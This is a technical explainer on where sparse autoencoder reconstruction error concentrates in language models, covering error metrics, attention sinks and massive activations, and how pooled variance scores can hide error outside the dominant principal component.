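# Where sparse autoencoder reconstruction error concentrates across layers, tokens and activation norms

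## What a sparse autoencoder reconstructs and how its error is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few learned directions. The raw state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers train SAEs because the learned directions often stand for something a person could name, while single numbers in the raw state rarely do. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a direction in GPT-4 that is active on remarks about human flaws and one in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on fawning praise.

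The sum almost never equals the original state. Subtracting the sum from the state leaves the SAE error, which varies with the layer of the model, the position in the text, the word being processed and the size of the state. The common ways of measuring this error give different answers about where it is largest.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as reading from a running vector, called the residual stream, and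 adding their output back into it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that could already have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. If the model represents more features than the stream has dimensions, their directions must overlap. This overlap is one reason single coordinates are hard to interpret, and it is why an SAE learns many more directions than the vector has coordinates.

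SAEs can also reconstruct the output of a single attention or MLP block before it is added to the residual stream. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The choice of site affects the size of the error and, even more, its consequences, because an error in one MLP's output is confined to one term of a long sum, while an error in the residual stream affects everything the earlier layers have passed on.

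### Encoder, sparse code, decoder

Let x be the activation at one token, a vector of d numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer vector f of M numbers:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix, b_enc a vector of constants, and σ a function that sets most of the M entries to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE with a direction of its own. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results, together with a constant vector:

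x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for what the model itself represents. The distinction is useful because some of the SAE error comes from features that have no latent. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token.

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Each SAE has 16 times that many latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on any one token.

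Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimize the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens (4 to 16 billion for the Gemma 2 SAEs) while keeping L0 low. These two aims conflict. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that reconstruction is trivial when there are as many active latents as dimensions. Even a very good dictionary should leave some error when only 50 latents are active for 4,096 dimensions.

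The error, x − x̂, matters because anyone who interprets a model through its SAE sees only x̂, so the list of active latents leaves out any step of the model's computation that depends on the error. The missing part can be substantial. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE they had trained on it, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, still listed how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, as an open problem. A reader could allow for a small, evenly spread error as background noise, but if the error is concentrated at particular layers or on particular tokens, interpretations of the model are least reliable there, and a reader can't tell this from the list of active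 latents.

Large reconstruction error is evidence that something is missing from an SAE's dictionary, but small error is not evidence that its latents are good. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, yet explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and supports a milder version of it with tests of more than 200 SAEs, in which better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably make an SAE more useful on practical tasks.

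### Four ways to keep the code sparse

The early SAEs set negative entries of f to zero (the function that does this is the ReLU) and added a penalty to the training loss, which became

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ‖f‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the latents' activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The trouble is that the sum depends on how large the activations are as well as on how many there are. Take a single latent with a direction of length one, whose correct activation is a. Training minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the minimum lies at f = a − λ/2. So the latent comes out too small by λ/2 every time it is active. This is shrinkage, and it means that part of the error of these SAEs lies along directions the dictionary already contains. The penalty also needs a guard. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain that an SAE could otherwise halve its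 activations, double the length of its directions and pay less for the same reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the directions at length one.

TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models at scale, drop the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The SAE is trained on squared error, usually with a small extra term that revives latents that have stopped activating. L0 is fixed at k, so every token gets the same number of active latents whether it is simple or complicated.

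BatchTopK makes k an average across tokens instead of a fixed count for each one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), the encoder keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n tokens. Outside training there is no batch to compare with, so the SAE uses a fixed threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80, and the cluster at the low end consisted of BOS tokens, which mark the beginning of a sequence.

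JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents on the token. That number changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient training cannot adjust the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the average loss from activations close to a threshold.

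A TopK SAE uses k latents for every token, so a token that needs more than k is reconstructed with more error. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents for such a token, which reduces its error but raises its count of active latents. Some tokens can therefore be harder to reconstruct than others even when a JumpReLU SAE's error curve is flat.

### Four measures of error

Write x_t for the activation at token t and x̂_t for its reconstruction. The most direct measure is the absolute squared error,

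E_t = ‖x_t − x̂_t‖²

The training loss uses squared error, which grows with the norm (length) of a token's activation vector. If the SAE misses the same fraction of two vectors and one has ten times the norm of the other, its squared error is a hundred times larger. This also distorts comparisons between layers. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports absolute error next to normalised scores for this reason, noting that later layers tend to have larger norms. According to the Alignment Forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, norms in GPT2-XL rise by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to roughly a factor of eight over the model's 48 layers. An SAE that missed the same fraction at every layer would therefore have more than 60 times as much squared error at the last layer as at the first.

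Dividing by the token's own squared norm removes the effect of size. This is the relative error:

r_t = ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² / ‖x_t‖²

Averaging relative error over tokens weights each token equally, so a small absolute error on a token with a short vector can count as much as a large one on a token with a long vector. Gao and colleagues in effect train on relative error, because they scale every activation to length one before the SAE receives it. However, relative error can make an SAE look better than it is. The denominator includes the mean activation, which all tokens share and which the SAE can reproduce through the constant b_dec without any active latents. If the mean accounts for half of a typical token's squared norm, an SAE with an empty dictionary can reach a relative error of around 50%.

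The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) takes the mean out of the denominator and adds up over tokens before it divides:

FVU = Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² / Σ_t ‖x_t − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. A score of 1 is what one gets by always predicting the mean, and a perfect reconstruction scores 0. Many papers report the same number the other way round, as variance explained, which is 1 − FVU. The order of operations matters a good deal. Leaving the mean aside, the pooled score is a weighted average of the relative errors:

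FVU ≈ Σ_t ‖x_t‖² r_t / Σ_t ‖x_t‖²

Each token is weighted by its squared norm, so tokens with much larger norms than the rest can dominate both sums. In many models a few tokens, often including the first, have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. A direction along which activations vary enormously can also dominate both sums. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) therefore also compute a content FVU, which leaves out the single direction of greatest variance.

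The fourth measure ignores the geometry and looks at the model's output. Researchers run the model on some text and record its cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually came next. They run it again with x̂ in place of x at one layer, and subtract:

loss increase = L(x̂) − L(x)

The literature also calls this delta LM loss or splice cost. It reflects errors only in directions that later layers use, so even a large error has no effect on it if those layers ignore its direction. It is also hard to localise because attention carries information forward, so a bad reconstruction at one token can raise the loss at a later token that is itself reconstructed very well.

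Many papers rescale the loss increase into a percentage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, to take the clearest statement, defines loss recovered (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) as

1 − (L(x̂) − L(x)) / (L(0) − L(x))

with L(0) the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect SAE scores 100% and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Setting the residual stream to zero wrecks a model so thoroughly, though, that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. The GPT-4 SAE that cost the model the equivalent of nine tenths of its training compute has a score of 98.2% on this scale. For that reason the raw loss increase is the safer number.

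Loss increase and squared error often rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between them when they held L0 fixed and changed only the dictionary size. The relationship is weaker under other changes. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU at 16, 32 and 64 active latents. BatchTopK had the lower squared error at all three settings but the lower loss increase only at 16. In the Gemma 2 SAEs, FVU was about the same for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the loss increase was consistently higher for the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 3. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the residual stream is a bottleneck. Later layers receive everything from earlier ones through it, so even a small error there can seriously harm the model's predictions, whereas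 one sub-layer's output is usually a small part of the total.

### One context, three answers

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ on a single piece of text. In a context of 128 tokens, the first token's activation has norm 3,000 and the other 127 activations each have norm 100. The SAE leaves 1% of the first token's squared norm unexplained and 20% of every other token's. The example ignores the mean activation, so the denominator of the pooled score is the sum of the squared norms.

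| | First token | Each other token | All 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 9,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,270,000 |
| Absolute squared error | 90,000 | 2,000 | 344,000 |
| Relative error | 1% | 20% | 19.9% (average) |
| Pooled FVU | | | 3.3% |

The first token has 45 times the absolute error of an ordinary token but only one twentieth of the relative error. The pooled FVU is 3.3%, even though the other 127 of the 128 tokens have a relative error of 20%, because the first token holds about 88% of the total squared norm and its own relative error is 1%. If the SAE reconstructed nothing on the other 127 tokens, the pooled FVU would rise only to 13%, and a paper could truthfully report that the SAE explains 87% of the variance.

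Where SAE error concentrates therefore depends on the measure. In this context, the SAE reconstructs the first token badly by one measure and better than any other token by another. The table is not enough to determine the fourth measure, the loss increase, because that depends on how later layers process the first token's very large vector, which can't be inferred from norms.

The scaling of activations during training affects how much each token counts in the loss, just as the choice of measure affects how much it counts in the reported error. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a site by one fixed number, so that the mean squared norm is 1. In the invented context, this changes the norms to about 10.6 for the first token and 0.35 for the others, which keeps the ratio at 30. An error of 1% of the first token's squared norm would still add 900 times as much to the training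 loss as an error of 1% of another token's. Gao and colleagues' scaling would give every token a norm of 1, so the first token would have only 1/128 of the total weight. SAEs trained in these two ways minimise different losses, and a comparison by either measure favours the SAE trained on it.

Lieberum and colleagues largely avoid this problem in the Gemma SAEs by excluding BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens, both from training and when computing FVU and loss increase. The Qwen Team instead drops activations with extremely large norms from training; in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, these outliers appeared especially at the first token of each sequence. Delisle and Tan exclude only padding. FVUs from these groups may therefore describe different sets of tokens even if they share a formula. In the invented context, removing the first token from the sum raises the score from 3.3% to 20% without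 any change to the SAE.

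## The first token and other attention sinks

The first token in the invented context had 30 times the norm of its neighbours, and real models produce similar gaps. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues measured residual-stream norms more than ten times larger at the first position than elsewhere, except in the earliest layers and the last one. Transformers build a huge, nearly constant vector at that position, largely regardless of the word there, and later tokens attend to it when no other position has more useful information.

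In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran models on text too long to keep in memory. Dropping the opening tokens from memory ruined the predictions. Keeping the first four restored them, but keeping only one or two did not. Xiao and colleagues called the opening tokens attention sinks because later tokens attend heavily to them regardless of their meaning. They think the models needed four because no single token reliably came first in their training data. Llama 2's developers, for example, added the BOS token before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with a random word.

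*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as a number in the residual stream whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, the residual stream at a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B contains about 40,000 numbers with a median size of about 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is around 2,600. The massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or newline.

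### How a sink forms

An attention head scores the current token's query against the key of each token up to and including that one. Softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors. Even when no token is relevant, the head must put its weight somewhere, and weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to the output. Gu, Pang and colleagues tested part of this account in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2025) by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, whose weights need not add up to one. With this change, models of up to a billion parameters formed no sinks.

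The first token is the obvious candidate because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. With nothing before it, the first token gives all its attention to itself, while every later token can receive a mixture. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work out what mixing does to the length of the result. Suppose that all value vectors have length one and that each has cosine α with some shared direction. If a token gives weight p_i to position i, the expected squared length of its attention output is

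α² + (1 − α²) Σ p_i²

At the first token, the sum and the squared length are both 1. A token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions has a sum of 0.1, and with α² = 0.5 its squared length is 0.55, because averaging cancels the parts in which the value vectors differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, run without its BOS token, the measured length of the first layer's attention output also falls, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth.

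That is a modest difference, and an early MLP makes it enormous. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the step in Llama and Qwen models. The MLPs in these models multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For a token that is about to become a sink, coordinate k of the output is approximately

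λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a single direction that all the affected coordinates share, and λ_k is very large for a few coordinates. An ordinary token has almost no component along s, and squaring makes a small component smaller still. The first token's attention output pushes it towards s in every text. Since the same s triggers all the affected coordinates, they become massive together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another.

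Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, also arrive at a quadratic form but narrow the trigger to one input channel of the MLP. They find that this channel, whose position is fixed in each model, determines whether a token develops massive activations.

The amplification happens early, usually in a single MLP. Sun, Canziani and colleagues place it in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B, the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B, and the fourth and fifth of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. In each of the seven models they probed, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations at the first position, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Periods and newlines can produce them later because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, much like a first token, which has nothing before it to attend to. Peng and colleagues cite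 a direct test of this idea by Li and colleagues. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it was enough to turn it into a sink, but lengthening its vector was not.

Once the early MLP has written the vector, it persists without further maintenance. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and the middle layers' additions to these coordinates are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the values already there.

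The huge vector attracts attention because of normalisation. Before each attention or MLP block, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. If a few coordinates account for nearly all of a vector's norm, rescaling shrinks the others to almost nothing. Different sink tokens therefore enter the attention heads as nearly the same vector. Their keys are nearly the same in every text, and training can align the queries of many heads with that one key. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than average despite its huge residual vector, so the attention it receives comes from the angle between key and query. Because its value vector is short, a head attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

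Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the vector by writing values of the opposite sign to the same coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second-to-last layer does this. Sinks are therefore mainly a problem for SAEs on the middle layers.

### A constant that the model depends on

The massive activations at a sink token hold almost no information about the text, but the model cannot work without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues set these activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear, and perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose from 5.47 to infinity. When they instead set the activations to their averages over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47.

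Delisle and Tan intervened on the MLPs that write the vector by removing the component along PC1, the direction of greatest variance, from a single MLP's output. Doing this at the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, and doing it at the fourth layer of Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.58 to 10.11. Removing a random direction changed the loss by at most 0.001. Restoring the PC1 component at the middle layer hardly helped, so the layers in between must already have depended on it.

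There is some disagreement about whether massive activations cause attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) presents sinks as a consequence of massive activations because they consistently appear in the layers after the massive activations start. That describes the usual pretrained models well, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models from scratch in which sink attention did not rise and fall with the largest activation. Their baseline, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-type model, had a largest activation of 3,818. Adding a second normalisation at the output of each block reduced this to 520 and left the amount of sink attention almost unchanged. Replacing the normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate reduced it to 153 and increased sink attention. Neither change made the model's predictions worse. Turning off weight decay (a training term that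 keeps weights small) raised the largest activation to 12,275 and reduced sink attention below the baseline.

An SAE's squared error depends on the size of the activation vector, not on how much attention the token receives. In a model without massive activations, a sink should therefore contribute about as much to the SAE's training loss as any other token. In a model with them, its contribution depends partly on details of the model's own training, such as weight decay.

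Massive activations can also appear in different layers in newer architectures. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models in which most layers use a form of attention that takes less compute and only some use full attention. When full-attention layers are rare, massive activations appear in isolated spikes just before each of them. As full-attention layers become more frequent, the spikes merge into something like the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. They occur on the usual tokens, which in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." are mainly "Summer" and the first period.

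### Which tokens are sinks in which models

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models by where their massive activations occur. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur at the first period or newline. In Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and Phi-2 they occur at the first token, at delimiters, and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

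The difference determines whether skipping the first token is enough to remove the problem. Delisle and Tan measured this through the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1). A few very long vectors that all point the same way create a direction of very high variance, and in Pythia-1.4B a token's position along PC1 correlates with its norm at more than 0.999. They recomputed PC1 at a middle layer for texts of up to 128 tokens, first on all tokens, then without the first position, and then without either the first position or special tokens such as BOS.

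| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual BOS token, the first position accounts for nearly all of the effect, and without it PC1 is an unremarkable direction. In Pythia and Qwen, dropping the first position changes very little, so other tokens must have massive activations too. Delisle and Tan found further evidence of this when they replaced each token's coordinate along PC1 with the average for its position in the text. The replacement was harmless in GPT-2 and Llama, where position alone determines which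 token is the sink, but it raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.15 to 3.29 in Pythia-1.4B.

The Llama run without BOS is surprising because only the input has changed. Peng and colleagues found that removing BOS from Llama-3.1-8B's input weakens the sink at position zero only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, about 95% of heads attend strongly to the first position with or without BOS. The most likely explanation that fits both this finding and the 91% in the table is that an ordinary first word becomes the main sink and some later tokens also develop massive activations. BOS normally seems to prevent those later massive activations.

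Without BOS, Gemma-2-2B has no dominant direction, so its massive activations depend on that particular token rather than on whichever token comes first. (The 66.7% in the middle column is probably an artefact of padding, which can push BOS out of the first position.) Peng and colleagues found the same dependence in Mistral-7B, where removing BOS cut the share of heads with a strong sink at the first position from 87% to 2%. They attribute this to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. The first token soon drops out of the window, so training does little to encourage a sink based on position alone. Gemma 2 uses sliding windows in half its layers, so the same explanation may apply.

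### Is the error high at sinks?

Gao and colleagues found that, by relative measures, SAEs on GPT-2 small reconstruct first positions far more easily than any others. Their scaling gives every token equal weight, so the first token's norm cannot have produced this result. An SAE needs very little capacity to represent a direction that is nearly the same in every text. In their dictionaries for layer 8, the third most frequently active latent always represented the first position, and its activation there was usually between 14.6 and 14.8. It was also weakly active on many other tokens, in no pattern they could interpret, and they suspect interference from other directions.

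A released SAE for Pythia-160M similarly scores better when the sinks are included. In texts of 128 tokens, Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 2.4% over all tokens and 4.0% without the first positions, which make up less than 1% of the tokens.

The pattern is reversed when error is measured by its effect on the loss. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with their reconstructions, the loss rose significantly more at the first position than elsewhere, but only at the layers where the first token has a huge norm. In the earliest layers and the last one, the increase at the first position was closer to that at other positions.

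The two results are compatible because the sink vector makes up most of the norm, while the prediction depends on the rest. Suppose the first token's vector, again of norm 3,000, consists of a constant sink part and a part of norm 100 that depends on the actual word. An SAE that reproduced the sink part perfectly and missed the other part completely would lose everything specific to the word, but its squared error would be only 10,000 against a squared norm of 9,000,000, a relative error of about 0.1%.

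In the middle layers, losing that part has little effect because normalisation has already shrunk it to a thirtieth of the vector's length. But the late layers cancel the sink part, and the model has to predict the second token from what remains. Small errors in the sink part then also matter. If the reconstruction makes the sink part 3% too long, the cancellation may leave a vector of norm 90, nearly as long as the part that was supposed to remain. This error is also only about 0.1% of the squared norm.

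Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that the large component at the first position serves attention at later tokens but is of no use for the first token's own prediction, so the model may subtract it at the end. Their measurements are consistent with this interpretation but do not separate it from other explanations. Restoring only the small part of the reconstruction would test it more directly.

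### SAEs trained without the extreme tokens

Gao and colleagues' training data included the sinks. Some researchers leave them out to keep training stable, which changes the results. To test the effect, Delisle and Tan trained two TopK SAEs on each of several models, with 64 active latents per token. One was a standard SAE. For the other, they removed every training activation that was more than ten times the median distance from the mean. They then evaluated both SAEs on all tokens and on ordinary tokens alone, those below the cutoff. The last column gives the model's loss when the reconstructions replace its activations.

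| Model | Training | FVU, all tokens | FVU, ordinary tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Standard | 0.004 | 0.094 | 4.11 |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 3.53 | 0.093 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 0.009 | 0.129 | 3.20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Filtered | 0.080 | 0.128 | 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Standard | 0.0004 | 0.014 | 2.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Filtered | 0.315 | 0.017 | 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 0.044 | 0.174 | 3.04 |
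| Gemma-2-2B | Filtered | 6.44 | 0.172 | 3.77 |

The filtered GPT-2 SAE has an FVU of 3.53, far worse than the 1 it would get by always returning the mean. Its encoder is linear until it selects the largest entries, so an input 30 times longer than usual produces latent activations roughly 30 times larger than usual. The decoder then adds up very large multiples of directions that have little to do with the sink. The resulting error is typically about 1.9 times (the square root of 3.53) as long as the distance between the activation and the mean.

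The two GPT-2 SAEs are almost equally good on ordinary tokens, so nearly all of the extra 1.2 in loss must come from the extreme tokens, of which GPT-2 has one per text. Because the loss is an average over all predictions, one bad reconstruction at the start must be harming predictions throughout the text. It can do this because many attention heads at later tokens depend on the sink's key and its small value vector. A corrupted sink no longer reliably attracts the attention it should, and the attention it does attract can bring in a harmful value vector.

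The pooled score is misleading for Pythia-1.4B. The filtered SAE's FVU over all tokens is 0.080, which is lower than its FVU on ordinary tokens and would pass for a good result in most papers, but the loss is 0.3 higher than with the standard SAE.

Filtering brought little benefit on ordinary tokens in this experiment. Their FVU fell by about 1.5% of its value in GPT-2, 1.4% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.4% in Pythia-1.4B, but rose by 23% in Qwen-2.5-7B. These results give weak support for using filtering to improve the reconstruction of ordinary text. The SAEs were small and trained on 5 million tokens, and filtering may well do more for the stability of larger training runs, which is the reason the Qwen Team gives for it.

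The Qwen Team's own SAEs show the same failure at one layer. *Qwen-Scope* does not specify its norm cutoff, so Delisle and Tan evaluated its SAEs for Qwen3-8B on all tokens and again after excluding tokens with norms above 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At layer 7, the SAE with 50 active latents has an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens and 0.24 with the high-norm tokens excluded. All three cutoffs removed the same 0.8% of tokens, so no token had a norm between 5 and 20 times the median. Each text had 128 tokens, so 0.8% is about one token per text. Using 100 active latents instead of 50 improves the FVU on the remaining tokens from 0.24 to 0.21 but worsens it on all tokens from 1.02 to 1.10.

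The pattern reverses deeper in the model. For SAEs with 50 active latents, FVU at layer 18 is 0.23 on all tokens and 0.33 without the extreme ones, and at layer 30 the values are 0.07 and 0.28. The SAEs evidently reconstruct the extreme tokens quite well in relative terms at these layers, perhaps because some remained in the training data. That is easy to believe at layer 30, where the extreme norms are only 10 to 20 times the median and a generous cutoff would include them. At layer 18 they exceed 20 times the median, as they do at layer 7, and it is unclear why the two layers differ.

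### What released SAEs leave out

Most users download SAEs instead of training them, so they may not know which tokens were excluded, even though every result depends on it. According to Delisle and Tan, two other large collections exclude start, end and padding tokens, as the Gemma 2 SAEs do: the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3 and the *Llama Scope* SAEs (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). *Llama Scope* contains 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of Llama-3.1-8B. *Qwen-Scope* filters by norm instead, and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rely on scaling, which limits the influence of the first token without removing it.

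Running an SAE from the Gemma or Llama collections on BOS applies it to a kind of vector absent from its training data. The filtered Gemma-2-2B SAE in the table is the closest measured equivalent, because that model's massive activations occur at BOS. Its FVU was 0.17 on ordinary tokens and 6.44 on all tokens. The exact numbers for a released SAE will differ, but an FVU near or above 1 from an SAE with a published FVU around 0.2 is a strong sign that the evaluation includes sinks. The latents active on BOS in such a case should not be interpreted, even though they may be active strongly enough to top a list of the most active latents in a text.

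Leaving BOS out of Llama's input moves the massive activations to ordinary words, as the 91% in the earlier table shows, and a filter for special tokens will not catch them there. Skipping BOS alone may also not be enough for chat models, because every conversation begins with the same few formatting markers, and Xiao and colleagues found that models can spread a sink over several opening tokens. Filtering by norm is safer in both cases. The gap between ordinary and extreme vectors is often so wide that the exact cutoff hardly matters, although layer 30 of Qwen3-8B is an exception.

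The simplest precaution when measuring loss is to keep the original activation at every excluded token and replace only the others. The sinks then keep working, and the loss increase reflects the tokens the SAE was trained to reconstruct.

Excluding sinks also affects comparisons between scores, because the share of sinks in a sample depends on how long the evaluator makes each text. With the released Pythia-160M SAE, Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 2.4% on texts of 128 tokens, 6.3% on texts of 512 and 11.9% on texts of 2,049. Longer texts have fewer first positions per token, so they contain a smaller share of the easily reconstructed, heavily weighted vectors that lower the score. The error outside PC1 changed little, at 19.4%, 18.9% and 17.8%.

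## How massive activations hide error in pooled scores

In a model with massive activations, an SAE can reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly and do far worse on everything else. The pooled score then mostly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs PC1, and the larger PC1's share of the variance, the more error in the other directions the score can hide.

### Splitting the score along PC1

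Let v be a vector of length one along PC1. Any vector splits into a part along v and a part perpendicular to v, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. This holds for the SAE error at each token, x_t − x̂_t, and for the token's deviation from the mean, x_t − x̄. Write E_1 and E_c for the total squared error along PC1 and outside it, and V_1 and V_c for the matching totals of squared deviation. Then

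FVU_total = (E_1 + E_c) / (V_1 + V_c)

PC1's share of the variance is w1 = V_1 / (V_1 + V_c). Each part also has an FVU of its own, FVU_PC1 = E_1 / V_1 and FVU_content = E_c / V_c. Substituting these gives

FVU_total = w1 · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1) · FVU_content

So the total is an average of the two scores, weighted by variance. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term is close to zero and

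FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w1)

In the middle layer of GPT-2, a single direction holds 96.85% of the variance (w1), so content FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained outside that direction, should be about 31.7 times total FVU. Delisle and Tan measured a total FVU of 0.00443 and a content FVU of 0.1406, which matches this ratio. The SAE explains 99.6% of the total variance but misses 14% of the variance outside that direction.

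PC1 holds little information about the text, so it is reasonable to call the rest "content". Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on the activations for four tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. On GPT-2, the classifiers averaged 80% accuracy with or without PC1. With PC1 alone, they averaged 38%, little better than guessing.

### The same SAEs under both scores

The ten models in this experiment were GPT-2, four Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Qwen-2.5-7B, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Delisle and Tan collected the residual stream at the middle layer of each model on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, cut into pieces of at most 128 tokens. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and four times as many latents in total as the stream has dimensions. They used five random seeds for most models and two or three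 for some of the larger ones. Each seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The table gives their results on 200,000 unseen tokens for every model except Llama-3.1-70B.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
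| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The SAEs leave between 11% and 33% of the content variance unexplained. The approximation is accurate to within 0.2% for every model, because error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of the total error.

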